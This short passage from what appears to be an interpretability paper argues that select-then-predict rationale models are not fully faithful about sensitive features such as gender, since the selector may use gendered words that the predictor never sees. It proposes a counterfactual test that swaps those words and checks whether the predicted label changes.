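The narrower claim does not support some uses that the word "faithful" might suggest. Jain and colleagues argue for faithful explanations partly because people need to know whether a model exploits sensitive features such as gender. If a rationale contains no gendered words, the predictor did not read any, but the selector or the support model may have used them to decide which other words to keep. Testing for this requires changing the gendered words in the full text, rerunning selection and prediction, and checking whether the label changes.
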